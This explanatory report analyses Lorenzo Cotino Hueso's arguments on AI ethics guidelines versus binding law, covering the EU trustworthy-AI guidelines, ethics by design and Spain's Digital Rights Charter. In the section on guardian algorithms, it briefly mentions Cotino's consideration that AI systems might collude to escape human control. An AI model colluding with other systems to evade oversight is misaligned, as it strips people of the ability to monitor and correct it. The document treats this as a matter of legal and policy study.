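# Lorenzo Cotino Hueso on AI ethics and binding law

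## Cotino's general argument: what ethics can do for law

Lorenzo Cotino Hueso is a Spanish professor of constitutional law who writes on artificial intelligence (AI), data protection and fundamental rights. Since the late 2010s he has asked what value AI ethics principles have alongside law that courts can enforce. He came to the question as a self-described sceptic, but his assessment of ethics was fairly favourable. He argued that ethics can prepare the ground for law, help people apply the law and be useful in some areas where law works badly, but that a legal response is also necessary.

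Cotino has held his chair at the University of Valencia since 2017, according to *Lorenzo Cotino Hueso and Francisco Pérez Bes, appointed president and deputy* (2025), a notice from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD). He has coordinated Derecho TICs, a network of specialists in technology law, since 2004, according to the Universidad de Valencia's *Reseñas de Lorenzo Cotino Hueso*. The justice committee of the Congress of Deputies ratified his nomination as president of the AEPD on 19 February 2025, and the king signed the decree appointing him on 25 February (*Real Decreto 142/2025, de 25 de febrero*, 2025, in the Boletín Oficial del Estado). His term is five years, and he still held the post in July 2026, when the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026) published a resolution he had signed. His main writings on ethics and law date from 2017 and 2019, before he joined the agency, when he was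 an academic.

In this report, ethics guidelines are published principles for developing and using AI that no court or authority can enforce as such. They are a form of soft law, which includes declarations, recommendations, charters and codes that guide conduct without being legally binding. Binding law consists of statutes, EU regulations and ratified treaties, which create legal duties. Someone denied a loan by a biased program can complain that the bank ignored a fairness guideline, but nobody has to act on that complaint. The person has a legal claim if the bank broke discrimination law. Fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, are those guaranteed by a constitution, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights or a human rights treaty. They are part of binding law, but most AI ethics guidelines also start from them, and Cotino's doubts begin with this overlap.

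### Eight uses for a sceptic

Cotino Hueso states his view most fully in *Ética en el diseño para el desarrollo de una inteligencia artificial*, a 2019 article in the *Revista Catalana de Dret Públic*. He admits there that lawyers from continental Europe, where legal culture centres on statutes, may be somewhat sceptical of AI ethics, and that he is too. The reason he develops is more that AI ethics repeats existing law than that it lacks enforcement. AI ethics declarations start from human dignity and fundamental rights, as constitutional and international law do, so a lawyer may find in them a string of commonplaces. A principle that AI must not discriminate adds little for a Spanish judge, who already applies article 14 of the constitution.

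But law has limits too, he goes on, and he lists eight things that ethics can contribute.

Half of the list is about making and interpreting rules. Ethics is one component of AI governance, alongside regulation, self-regulation and public policy. It lets people think through the deep questions before anyone drafts a legal answer. It supplies ideas for later rules, as well as limits that those rules must make precise. It also helps lawyers interpret existing rules and apply them to particular cases. Cotino's article includes an example of ethics contributing to later rules. In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords recommended a voluntary AI code that organisations could sign and that might eventually become the basis for legislation.

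The other four uses concern conduct that the law regulates late or not at all. Cotino thinks ethics suits companies, technical fields and professions because they can govern themselves through codes of conduct, and because ethics committees are more effective there. Ethics can also give early warning of risks and identify practices that are lawful but that society finds unacceptable. Finally, it can win personal commitment from developers and the public, which makes it easier to teach and spread a shared culture around AI.

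Cotino himself describes these uses as potential. He gives no case in which an AI guideline stopped a harmful product or changed a judgment. He described 2019 as early for specific and comprehensive regulation but the right time to proclaim an ethics of AI. Some of the uses he lists also depend on law. Ethics can help interpret rules only where rules exist, and it is useful as a source of future rules only if legislators draw on it. In a country with no AI law, early warning, the detection of lawful wrongs, self-government by companies and a shared culture could still do some good, but the other uses could do very little.

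Two outside sources support the list, but they differ on whether ethics should supplement law or replace it. Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who chaired the scientific committee of AI4People, a European project on AI ethics, wrote with colleagues in 2018 that compliance with the law is necessary but "significantly insufficient". They argued that an organisation that also thinks ethically can spot uses of AI that society will welcome and avoid costly mistakes, including ones that no law forbids. In its evidence to the House of Lords, the law firm Baker McKenzie wanted government to support industry self-regulation by providing ethical frameworks instead of legal ones. It contrasted this early intervention with regulation that arrives after something has gone wrong.

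Cotino Hueso cites both Floridi and Baker McKenzie on the preventive value of ethics, but he does not address the words "instead of". Their views of law are incompatible. Floridi treats law as a minimum that ethics goes beyond, while Baker McKenzie would have left out part of that minimum, at least while developers were still working on the technology. Cotino concludes that law must respond as well, which agrees with Floridi's view.

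### An integrity system for AI

Cotino wanted ethics to move beyond declarations to concrete procedures, committees and compliance systems. Borrowing a phrase from the playwright Lope de Vega, he wrote that it was time to pass "from the muses to the theatre". His model was the integrity system, which combines an organisation's codes, training, ethics bodies, monitoring and sanctions. The model comes from public-sector ethics. English-speaking countries have the longer tradition of it, and crisis and distrust of politics had pushed other governments towards it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, recommended in 2017 that countries build coherent systems of this kind. Cotino also pointed to the compliance programmes that companies run to prevent corporate crime, and to biomedicine, where codes and committees are well established.

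Combining the OECD text with work by Rafael Jiménez Asensio, a Spanish writer on public integrity, he sets out what AI would need, step by step:

1. Commitment: a strategy, a clear division of responsibilities, and a decision on what to leave to self-regulation.
2. Policy: an ethics policy for AI, including codes of conduct that operate alongside the law.
3. Culture: leadership, training for the people involved and for society at large, and open debate in which people can denounce dangers and bad practice.
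4. Accountability: bodies that supervise what happens and let those affected take part, with responsibility and even sanctions for anyone who breaches the principles.

Cotino had a detailed example of codes and committees available in the annex to a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics. It says designers should build in emergency stop buttons, make a robot's decisions traceable, and obtain a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in real surroundings or on people. The committee's review has to be independent of the research, and the annex recommends a mix of disciplines, with at least one member trained in philosophy, ethics or law. Users may not turn robots into weapons. Much of this reads like a statute, but the Parliament's advisers had proposed that the annex should not take legal form. AI4People wanted to require every organisation that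 develops or uses AI to have an ethics review board, which would take a law.

Cotino saw this weakness. He draws on Jean-Marc Sauvé, a French jurist whose commission on conflicts of interest in public life reported in 2011. Sauvé warned that prevention is essential, but that control also needs concrete legal guarantees and nobody should leave the matter in "ethical solitude". One of his suggestions is to hand control to an authority. A committee that a company appoints, pays and can dissolve has little hold over that company. If a statute requires the committee to exist and protects its members, they can more safely refuse what the company wants. But such a statute makes the last step of the integrity system partly a matter of binding law.

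Later events suggest that the warning was sound. Llano Alonso, a legal scholar at the University of Seville, recounts in *Ética(s) de la Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho* (2024) that Microsoft closed the "ethics and society" team in its AI division in March 2023, partly because managers wanted OpenAI's conversational models to reach customers as fast as possible. Elon Musk also dismissed Twitter's small ethical AI team when he bought the company in October 2022 and cut half its staff. Llano Alonso calls it "ethics washing" when companies display ethical commitments to cover a commercial strategy. His examples count against Cotino's claim that ethics works especially well inside companies, or at least show that it works there only as long as management wants it to. Llano Alonso's remedy is a metaethics of AI, an inquiry into what justifies moral judgments about the technology. It is hard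 to see how that would have saved the Microsoft team, whereas Sauvé's legal guarantees at least address the problem.

### What law must add

The 2019 article discusses law itself only briefly. Cotino Hueso writes that a legal response is also necessary, through both classic and new instruments, and refers readers to a companion article of the same year, *Riesgos e impactos del big data, la inteligencia artificial y la robótica*. He says that article classifies the risks of AI, from mass errors and discrimination to existential danger, and compares models of regulation. He favours the precautionary principle, which means acting on a serious risk before anyone has proved the damage. He also favours techniques of "active responsibility", which oblige those who run a system to deal with its risks in advance.

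Two years earlier, Cotino Hueso (2017) had been more specific. *Big data e inteligencia artificial* argues that ethics has to be at the base of the solutions, but law has to put them into effect. Much of the article explains why the law of the time fell short. Data protection relied mainly on consent, which he argues had broken down long before. People agree by default, and nobody can meaningfully agree to purposes and algorithms that are still unknown. Lawyers trained to think about individual rights are also badly placed to handle harms that are too slight for any one person to notice but serious for a whole group. And a firm can escape data protection law by removing names and identifiers from its data, even though its use of those data may still affect people's other rights.

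The 2017 article proposes mostly legal remedies. Cotino wanted stronger preventive duties for those who process data, strong powers for independent authorities over data brokers (firms that trade in personal information), and access to algorithms for regulators, academics and consumer associations. He also backed a wider right of access so that individuals could learn what a company had calculated from their data and how it had used the result. An ethics code cannot provide these remedies, because each requires power over someone who would rather refuse. But Cotino was not enthusiastic about heavy regulation. He warned against obstructing innovation and left open how much to leave to self-regulation.

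Llano Alonso agrees with Cotino that ethics comes first, since people need to know the ethical questions before they come to the rules that regulate AI. Cotino's list presents ethics as largely a forerunner of law, the "initial guide" to legal solutions, but in 2019 he could not test whether the ethical debate would still matter once binding rules had been agreed. Llano Alonso was writing in early 2024, just after the EU institutions had reached agreement on the AI Act, the EU's binding regulation on AI. He argued that the ethical debate was still urgent even with the law agreed, because people were making money from AI systems without accepting responsibility for the damage or respecting any code of conduct.

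### Prevention and reaction

Much of Cotino's 2019 argument depends on his claim that ethics is especially preventive, whereas law mainly responds after someone has broken a rule.

His own work makes this hard to maintain. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges organisations to build data protection into their systems from the outset (article 25) and to assess the impact of risky processing before they begin it (article 35). In 2017 Cotino Hueso described these duties as proactive and preventive rather than reactive. He thought big data projects were clear candidates for compulsory assessment because they usually profile people and feed into decisions with legal effects. He also wanted to extend both duties to discrimination. A lender, for example, would then have to check its scoring program for bias before using it. Even in the 2019 article, a few pages before he draws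 the contrast, he calls privacy by design an essential principle of the GDPR.

A narrower version of Cotino's claim might hold. He wrote "especially", and he ties law's reaction to the breach of a rule, which can come well before any harm. An authority can fine a company for skipping its impact assessment, but only after the company has skipped it. However, the sanctions in his integrity system also follow a breach, so timing does not separate ethics from law. Scope separates them better, because the GDPR's precautions apply only to the processing of personal data, while an ethics committee can object to any lawful product as soon as someone proposes it, even if it cannot enforce the objection.

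This weakens Baker McKenzie's case more than Cotino's. If legislators can require precautions, wanting to act early gives them no reason to prefer ethical frameworks to legal ones. Cotino's argument requires only that ethics add something to law, and he later revised the contrast himself. In *Inteligencia artificial en las aulas para que el humano sea mejor jurista*, his introduction to a journal issue on law teaching, he describes law as moving from a generally reactive model towards preventive ones that use tools such as risk analysis and impact studies. He wants law students to learn this way of working, which he says includes "ethical-technological compliance".

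## The EU ethics guidelines and ethics by design

Cotino's main example of AI ethics in 2019 was a set of EU guidelines. The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. It asked the group for ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. Cotino used the guidelines as a detailed example to support his view that ethics can help law. He was also fairly enthusiastic about ethics by design, an idea in the guidelines that means building ethical and legal requirements into an AI system from the start of development.

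### From the draft to the final text

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The draft gave trustworthy AI two components. The first, "ethical purpose", meant respecting fundamental rights, existing regulation and ethical principles. The second was technical robustness, because a well-meant system that works badly can still hurt people. The draft set out five principles, ten requirements that were more concrete, and a checklist of questions for anyone developing or using a system. The group took the principles from AI4People, the project whose scientific committee Floridi chaired. Four come from medical ethics, and AI4People added the fifth, explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it.

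Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven who coordinated the group for the Commission, recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that a six-week public consultation on the draft drew over 500 comments. The group published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The journal received Cotino's article on 20 March and accepted the final version on 15 April. He added a few remarks on the new guidelines but mainly analyses the draft.

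| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Ethical purpose (including respect for law); technical robustness | Lawful; ethical; robust |
| Principles | Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice, explicability | Respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, explicability |
| Requirements | Accountability; data governance; design for all; human oversight; non-discrimination; human autonomy; privacy; robustness; safety; transparency | Human agency and oversight; robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability |
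| Checklist | 82 questions | 147 questions, by Cotino's count |

The group reduced the ten requirements to seven by merging eight of them into four. It kept accountability and transparency, and added societal and environmental well-being. It also dropped beneficence (the duty to do good) from the principles, which Smuha lists as one of the points that most divided the group. Cotino's article still describes all five principles, including beneficence, as the pillars of European AI. The final text also has a new section on conflicts between principles, under which developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off.

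Cotino's figure for the draft checklist is correct if every question mark is counted, since its 62 bullet points contain 82 questions. By his own figures, the final list was 79% longer, though he says it had doubled. In his conclusion, he refers more loosely to over a hundred questions.

### What the restatement adds

The group derived its principles from human dignity and fundamental rights, so Cotino expected lawyers to find them commonplace. If those rights are already legally binding, the purpose of restating them as ethical principles is not obvious.

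The draft gives an example that starts with the right to dignity and derives from it the principle of autonomy, that people should be free to make choices about their own lives. Informed consent puts autonomy into practice. The checklist includes questions about how users can find out about valid consent and how they can revoke it. These questions are more useful to an engineer than the statement that human dignity is inviolable. But the GDPR gives people the right to withdraw consent, so here the checklist mostly directs the engineer to what the law already requires. Consent was also a poor example for a reader like Cotino, who had argued in 2017 that it no longer protected people.

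The restatement also reaches more people than the EU Charter, which is addressed to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. Companies mostly encounter fundamental rights through legislation such as the GDPR or discrimination law. The guidelines address everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, so they can cover conduct that this legislation misses. In *Laying down the law on AI*, Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had a seat on the expert group, expected that principles based on Charter rights would be easier to turn into regulation later.

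The technology lawyer Ramak Molavi Vasse'i (2019) objected in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that the same requirement could now be both a binding norm and a non-binding principle. Companies might take this as weakening the law. Molavi Vasse'i thought the Commission could have referred directly to human rights, which have an established method for resolving conflicts between them. The objection is strongest where the guidelines only repeat a legal duty, as in the checklist question about whether a system complies with the GDPR. It is weaker where the guidelines turn a right into a practical question or deal with something no statute covers.

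Some people who commented on the draft had similarly complained that it confused law with ethics, or even that it suggested "ethics washing", here meaning the use of ethical principles in place of regulation. According to Smuha, the group set up a small legal task force to remove that risk. The task force separated legal from ethical obligations, and "lawful" became the first of three components.

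Cotino suggested that this "perhaps" gave law a more important role. The change was mainly in presentation. Both the draft and the final guidelines assume that developers comply with the law, and the final guidelines don't explain what compliance requires. Access Now complained that the final guidelines "entirely omit the legal component" beyond stating that AI systems must respect applicable laws. It wanted a full survey of the legislation that applied to AI and the gaps in it. The expert group left questions of new law to its second document, the policy recommendations of June 2019, where it asked the EU to consider compulsory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

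### Ethics as a European brand

Cotino defended the guidelines partly on economic grounds. Judging by patents, research groups and investment, he thought the EU was badly placed to compete in AI, but he called its strategy intelligent. In his view, the EU cannot give up its high standards of fundamental rights, so it might as well sell them to the world. Or, since it has trouble competing in AI generally, it can offer a specific product, ethical AI. Strict ethics could still look naive, as a burden on European companies that their American and Chinese rivals escape. Cotino also reported a warning from the Commission's ethics advisers that development could move to regions with lower standards.

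The expert group made much the same argument in its draft, where it hoped to develop "a unique brand of AI" whose trustworthiness would encourage people to use it. But it admitted that Europe could only broadcast its ethical approach if it was globally competitive. That is a problem if the brand is supposed to make up for a lack of competitiveness. Cotino cites no evidence that customers prefer ethical AI or would pay more for it.

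Commenters in the consultation found "made in Europe" too narrow and wanted the framework to apply to all AI used in Europe, wherever it was made. This would protect Europeans better, but the standard would no longer distinguish European products, because American ones would have to meet it too.

The brand argument also depends on rivals neglecting ethics. In his article's abstract, Cotino Hueso writes that the United States and especially China attach no importance to the subject. His own survey of the field suggests otherwise, at least for the United States. He praises the Federal Trade Commission's 2016 analysis of big data and discrimination, and describes the Partnership on AI, in which the large technology companies and dozens of other organisations proclaimed seven principles in 2018.

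The premise soon looked even weaker. In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members, including the United States, and six other countries adopted principles for trustworthy AI. In June the G20 supported principles drawn from the OECD's in a declaration that, Smuha points out, China and Russia also backed. Molavi Vasse'i found the same list of principles in the Beijing AI Principles, despite China's surveillance and censorship, and concluded that the difference must lie in how the principles are interpreted.

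Cotino may still have been right that the EU took ethics more seriously in practice. Signing a declaration commits a state to little, and Smuha calls the OECD principles relatively abstract. But if China and the United States proclaim similar principles, Europe cannot present them as its own. It would need to offer something else, such as credible enforcement, which requires binding law.

### Ethics by design

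Cotino considers ethics by design the most distinctive feature of the European brand. He starts from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that computer code regulates behaviour, as law does. For example, a driver can break a speed limit and risk a fine, but a speed limiter in the engine prevents the car from exceeding it.

He then cites Nicolas Petit, a law professor and member of the expert group, who in 2017 described a way of regulating AI that deliberately uses this effect. Under this approach, regulators can have a rule built into the technology itself, so that the system complies with it.

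The legal precedent for ethics by design is article 25 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to build in data protection. They can meet this duty partly by using only the data they need for each purpose, and authorities can fine organisations that ignore it.

The last step extends the method beyond data protection. In its December 2018 plan, the Commission wanted developers to implement ethical and legal principles from the beginning of the design process. The plan mentioned data protection, competition law and unbiased data, and Cotino adds transparency and explicability. The expert group's draft describes two techniques. Developers can write rules that control what a system does, or set boundaries and have a separate process monitor whether the system stays within them. The group thought these techniques could build in compliance "at least to a certain extent", a qualification Cotino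 leaves out.

A hiring system can illustrate why the qualification matters. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for jobs at a transport company, and a program shortlists 120 of the men (20%) and 48 of the women (12%). The developers have included an easily coded bias check that blocks a shortlist if the success rate of one sex is less than 80% of the other's. Here it is 60%, so the program stops and alerts a member of staff, which is also easy to code.

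But suppose the company requires a lorry licence, which 300 of the men and 120 of the women have. The program has shortlisted 40% of the licence holders of each sex, so the list would have passed a check that compared only qualified applicants. Which comparison is right depends on whether the job really requires a licence, and under EU discrimination law an employer may have to justify a requirement that puts women at a particular disadvantage. Someone also has to choose the 80% threshold and decide which groups to compare. Under the draft checklist, developers decide for themselves which definitions of fairness apply to their system. The group also warned that correcting bias can conflict with privacy. For example, a company needs data on people's ethnic origin to check for ethnic discrimination.

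Ricard Martínez Martínez's *Inteligencia artificial desde el diseño* (2019), published in the same issue of the journal, proposed a more legal version. Martínez, who also teaches constitutional law at Valencia, models his "regulatory compliance by design" on data protection by design. The team first receives ethical and legal training, then identifies what the project requires, integrates the rules into the design and documents its compliance. The process continues from programming to sale and for as long as the AI system is in use.

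In the hiring example, the company would have to establish what discrimination law requires and record why the job needs a licence, and a judge could later examine those reasons. This makes Martínez's version easier to enforce than Cotino's, which mixes legal rules with ethical principles. But a process limited to legal compliance would miss practices that are lawful but socially unacceptable, which Cotino wanted ethics to detect. Martínez also gives a good reason not to rely on penalties after the event, which is that successful technology companies have been able to pay fines and compensation so easily that these have become part of their costs.

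### Guardian algorithms

Developers can leave out a check or build it incorrectly, so someone has to inspect the result. Cotino takes up a proposal by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who argued in 2018 that human auditors, inspectors and judges could not ensure on their own that AI systems obeyed the law. They wanted "AI guardians", programs that examine other AI programs. Developers would also have to design intelligent systems so that people or other systems could monitor them.

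Cotino's early examples included Audit-AI, from the recruitment company Pymetrics, and Fairness Flow, which Facebook used to look for bias in its own algorithms. He had no doubt that such tools were worth backing, but they raised the question of who controls the controller. The Etzionis proposed an off switch. Cotino argued that the same ethical principles and legal rules should apply to the guardian systems, and that people must be able to monitor them too. He also considered whether AI systems might collude to escape human control, though he thought, following expert opinion at the time, that this was some decades away.

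His answer is sensible but incomplete. A guardian could test thousands of shortlists from the hiring program faster than any inspector, but someone would still have to choose which definition of fairness it uses. It also matters who runs it, because a company that audits itself with its own tool can ignore the result, just as it can ignore an ethics committee it appoints. Cotino reports one proposal to address this by making verification algorithms independent and entrusting them to outside certification bodies. An off switch likewise works as a control only if someone outside the company has the power to use it or order its use.

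### A first step or a delay

Three members of the expert group, Access Now and the consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC, supported the guidelines on the day they appeared but called them only a first step. Ursula Pachl of BEUC said that "ethics are not enforceable protections", according to BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step* (2019). The three organisations wanted the EU to update its safety, liability, consumer and data protection law, improve enforcement and create new consumer rights over algorithms. Access Now added that open ethical reflection has its place, but only after a developer has met all legal and human rights requirements.

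Molavi Vasse'i went further in October 2019, calling the guidelines "a procrastination of effective law enforcement". Molavi Vasse'i counted about half the group as speaking for industry and fewer than ten of its 52 members as representing consumers or human rights. Two members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the machine-learning expert Urs Bergmann, had drawn up "red lines" with other stakeholders. These included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and automated facial identification. Citing Metzinger's account in a newspaper, Molavi Vasse'i writes that industry representatives pressed to have the term "red lines" removed, and the red lines became "critical concerns". The December 2018 draft already had a section under that heading, so the change seems to have come before the public consultation.

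Molavi Vasse'i also cites an experiment on whether ethics codes affect decisions. Researchers presented 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with ethical dilemmas about software, and showed some of them the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. They found no statistically significant difference between the answers of participants who saw the code and those who did not. This is a problem for Cotino's hope that ethics can win developers' personal commitment. But the experiment tested only the effect of seeing a code, and Cotino wanted codes to come with training, monitoring and sanctions.

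Smuha had replied to earlier critics in August, two months before Molavi Vasse'i's article. She argued that it was wrong to blame the group for writing non-binding guidelines, because the Commission had asked for them and expert groups cannot make law. She thought ethics and law were both necessary and that neither was enough alone. EU legislation already applied to AI, the Commission was reviewing parts of it, and nobody had declared a moratorium on new rules. In June, the group had raised the possibility of binding rules in its recommendations.

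This is a good answer to the claim that the guidelines were meant to replace law. Molavi Vasse'i does not show that they delayed any particular statute. The evidence of a general reluctance to regulate is more suggestive, and includes a panel at a Commission event in June 2019 titled "50 shades of self-regulation". Smuha is less convincing on the influence of industry. She says that no stakeholder group could impose its views, because the experts adopted the guidelines by consensus, and that disagreements often cut across those groups. But a consensus rule also makes it easier to block proposals, which fits Metzinger's account of what happened to the red lines.

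Cotino shared some of this impatience with principles. His 2019 article closes with a call to go "de las musas al teatro", from the muses to the theatre. The muses were the generic and mostly settled principles of an "ethereal" ethics. His example of the theatre was the final checklist, which developers could answer at the start of any AI project. He also wanted lawyers to work alongside engineers.

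The checklist is more concrete than the principles. The draft version already included questions about who is accountable if things go wrong, whether a self-learning system has a stop button and whether anyone has tested the fall-back plan. But developers did not have to answer them or show anyone their answers. The list was also untested when Cotino praised it. Smuha writes that the group had wanted to test it on several use cases before publication but ran out of time. The Commission instead agreed to a pilot phase, which was to run until December 2019.

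## Spain's Digital Rights Charter: a soft text beside a weak law

In 2021 the Spanish government adopted a Digital Rights Charter, a non-binding statement of the rights people have in the digital environment. Spain already had a binding statute covering some of the same rights, Organic Law 3/2018, so Cotino could compare soft law with binding law. He found both disappointing, mainly because they were vague.

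### How the Charter came about

The government set up an expert advisory group in June 2020, and the news site ESMARTCITY (2020) reported that an open consultation would contribute to the group's work. A draft went out for public comment in November. Cotino Hueso writes in *La Carta de Derechos Digitales*, a book of commentary he coordinated in 2022, that the consultation drew more than 250 contributions. He dates the charter's adoption to June 2021, but the published text cites a law of 9 July. The prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, presented the charter on 14 July and said it put Spain at the international forefront in protecting citizens' rights, according to *Sánchez presents the Digital Rights Charter* (2021), a notice from his office, La Moncloa.

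The Charter has 28 sections, which cover freedom, equality, public participation, work and business, and particular settings such as health and AI. La Moncloa's *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2021) states in its introduction that the Charter "no tiene carácter normativo", meaning that it has no legal force. It aims to describe how existing rights apply to new technology and to suggest principles and policies to public authorities. The introduction also states that the Charter does not try to create new fundamental rights.

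### Cotino's part in it

Cotino was not in the advisory group. La Moncloa's summary of the *Carta de Derechos Digitales* lists Ricard Martínez, who had proposed "regulatory compliance by design" in 2019, among the members. The Charter declares that a principle of the same name applies fully to digital development.

Cotino contributed from outside, through two organisations. He coordinated the proposals of OdiseIA, an association on the social and ethical impact of AI. Its legal group submitted more than 30 pages, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 13 de mayo de 2024* (2024). The other organisation was DAIA, a network on administrative law and AI that he helped found in 2019, which commented on an early internal version and the public draft. The Charter largely adopted one of his ideas, that officials who depart from an algorithm's proposal should have to explain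 why.

His proposal for "guarantees of social impact" was more original. It applied to public authorities that use anonymised or non-personal data to make important political decisions about resources and services. Suppose a regional health service analyses anonymised data on journeys and appointments, and closes the clinics that a program ranks lowest. Data protection law does not cover anonymous data, and no patient receives an individual decision to appeal against. Under Cotino's proposal, the health service would have to disclose that it had used the program, what data went into it, how it worked and how its results had been evaluated. It would also have to let the civil society groups most concerned take part, and further rules could require a study of the social impact. This would address the harms to groups that had worried him in 2017.

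The Charter is less ambitious. It calls for assessing the impact on digital rights when algorithms are to make automated or semi-automated decisions. In *La Carta de Derechos Digitales*, a chapter for a judicial training course, Cotino Hueso (2024) says these assessments cover social and collective effects and involve civil society. That description is closer to his own proposal than to the sentence he quoted from the Charter in 2022.

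### A wish list that asked for little

Cotino's 2024 assessment repeats, often word for word, what he wrote in 2022. He thinks a charter without legal force was a good idea because it could go further than the existing statute. It could even have been a "carta a los Reyes", the letter in which Spanish children ask the Three Kings for presents. Since nobody would have been legally obliged to fulfil it, its drafters could have set ambitious goals and shown courts and legislators how to fill the gaps in the law.

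Cotino Hueso thought they had missed this opportunity. He found that legislation or case law had already clearly established most of what the Charter contains. Many provisions only undertake to promote or encourage something. In 2022 he had called this lack of commitment striking in a text that did not aim to be binding.

The consultation draft, *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2020), was firmer in places than the final text, which supports his criticism. The draft said that public authorities would pursue policies "assuring a right" to universal and affordable internet access. The final text says only that such access "will be promoted" and that authorities "may" pursue policies to guarantee it. The draft also required prior approval of any algorithmic system used for official decisions, a safeguard that Cotino later listed among those missing from the Charter. But some changes made the text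 stronger. For example, the final version requires a court order to identify someone who uses a pseudonym online, whereas the draft referred only to the cases and guarantees provided by law.

A government may weaken even a charter that has no legal force because it expects courts, opponents and campaigners to quote its promises back to it. If so, Cotino's comparison with a children's letter is too optimistic, because the more influence a charter is likely to have, the more carefully a government will limit what it promises.

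Cotino thinks the Charter's systematic arrangement of rights is valuable in itself, and he considers the section on public administration one of its best. He also praises its provisions on pseudonyms, neurotechnology and products designed to wear out early. He says the Charter "without doubt" influenced the European declaration on digital rights of 2022 and the Ibero-American charter of 2023, but his only evidence is that the Spanish text came first. He thinks it goes well beyond both, since dozens of countries had to accept those texts. He also finds it deeper than Portugal's digital rights charter of 2021, though he notes that Portugal's is a statute.

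### A statute that mostly names rights

Spain's constitution requires fundamental rights to be developed through organic laws, which need an absolute majority in the lower house of parliament. One of these, Organic Law 3/2018, deals mainly with data protection, but legislators added a set of digital rights halfway through its passage. Cotino thinks they did this too hastily and left some of those rights in "no man's land". A statute is supposed to give a right the content that a constitution can leave to courts and later legislation.

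Cotino says a statute is of little use if it merely affirms internet access or net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. EU law on net neutrality is more detailed. A 2015 regulation sets out how providers must treat traffic, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled against contracts that exempt some applications from a customer's data limit while blocking or slowing others. Cotino thinks the Charter could have incorporated those rulings, but it instead restates the principle and refers to the exceptions in European law.

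Cotino says that naming the right to disconnect from work in the statute added practically nothing. This is a little harsh, since article 88 requires employers to draw up an internal policy after hearing workers' representatives. But the article leaves much of the right's content to that policy and to collective bargaining, so an employee whose manager writes at midnight may have little to rely on.

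The right of rectification, which lets people demand that inaccurate information about them be corrected, has more detailed rules, but Cotino Hueso calls them especially deficient. The statute also gives people a right to have old news updated, for example when a website still reports an arrest years after an acquittal. He wrote in 2024 that these rights had so far had no impact and that the Charter did not significantly improve on them.

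These examples complicate his 2019 argument that law would supply what ethics could not. Organic Law 3/2018 is binding, but a statutory right protects people only if legislators also specify who must do what and give someone the power to enforce it. Without those provisions, the statute differs little from the Charter in practice.

### Old rights and new ones

Cotino advises exploring how far courts can interpret existing rights before giving in to "the temptation" of recognising new ones, because existing rights come with guarantees. In Spain, someone who alleges a breach of the main constitutional rights can use a priority procedure in the ordinary courts and may then appeal to the Constitutional Court. A newly proclaimed digital right has neither remedy unless legislators provide them or a court connects the new right to one that already has them.

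In 2008, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems from the general right of personality, so the new protection had constitutional force from the start. Cotino Hueso cites this right as a precedent for the Charter's section on cybersecurity. The Charter's right to cybersecurity has no constitutional force, and he points out that it leaves penalties to existing law.

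People who favour new rights can reply that old ones may be too general for the public, or an engineer, to understand what is at stake. Cotino partly agrees. He says that recognising new rights has significant symbolic and educational value, and that digital rights ought to appear in the Spanish constitution, though reforming it is difficult. But whether a right is new or an extension of an old one, he considers it vital to define precisely what people can demand and to create effective ways of protecting it.

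Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data its headset had collected from a user. The case shows that a new right can do more than educate people, at least when it is in a constitution and a court can enforce it.

### Decisions only humans may take

One of the Charter's more ambitious provisions is a "reservation of humanity" for discretionary decisions by public authorities. A decision is discretionary if the law leaves the authority a choice. An official has discretion when deciding which theatre deserves a grant, but not when calculating a pension from a fixed formula.

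The charter's 2020 draft required people to make discretionary decisions unless a rule with the rank of a statute ("una norma con rango de ley") allowed automation. The final text allows automation wherever rules provide for it with adequate safeguards. A ministry could therefore allow it by regulation, without a vote in parliament. Cotino Hueso regretted this change in 2022, but in 2024 he described the provision as requiring specific authorisation by law, which is stricter than the final text.

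DAIA had wanted a statute to authorise automation for each type of procedure, because article 41 of Law 40/2015, on the public sector, already authorises automated administrative acts in general terms. If such a general authorisation were enough, requiring statutory authorisation would have almost no effect. German law is stricter, allowing fully automated administrative acts only if legislation permits them and the authority has no discretion.

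The reservation also does not cover cases where a program influences a decision that a human formally makes, which Cotino calls a "flight from law". For example, the Spanish tax authorities use automated systems to select people for inspection. A royal decree of 2007 keeps the selection methods confidential and prevents taxpayers from appealing against their selection. An official carries out the inspection, so the reservation is satisfied even though a program may have chosen whom to inspect. Cotino wanted authorities to state how far a system had determined the outcome in advance, but the Charter requires them only to say whether the system makes the decision.

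Cotino's 2024 chapter names no binding Spanish rule that had adopted the reservation. He hopes that future legislation will better regulate the guarantees in this part of the Charter.

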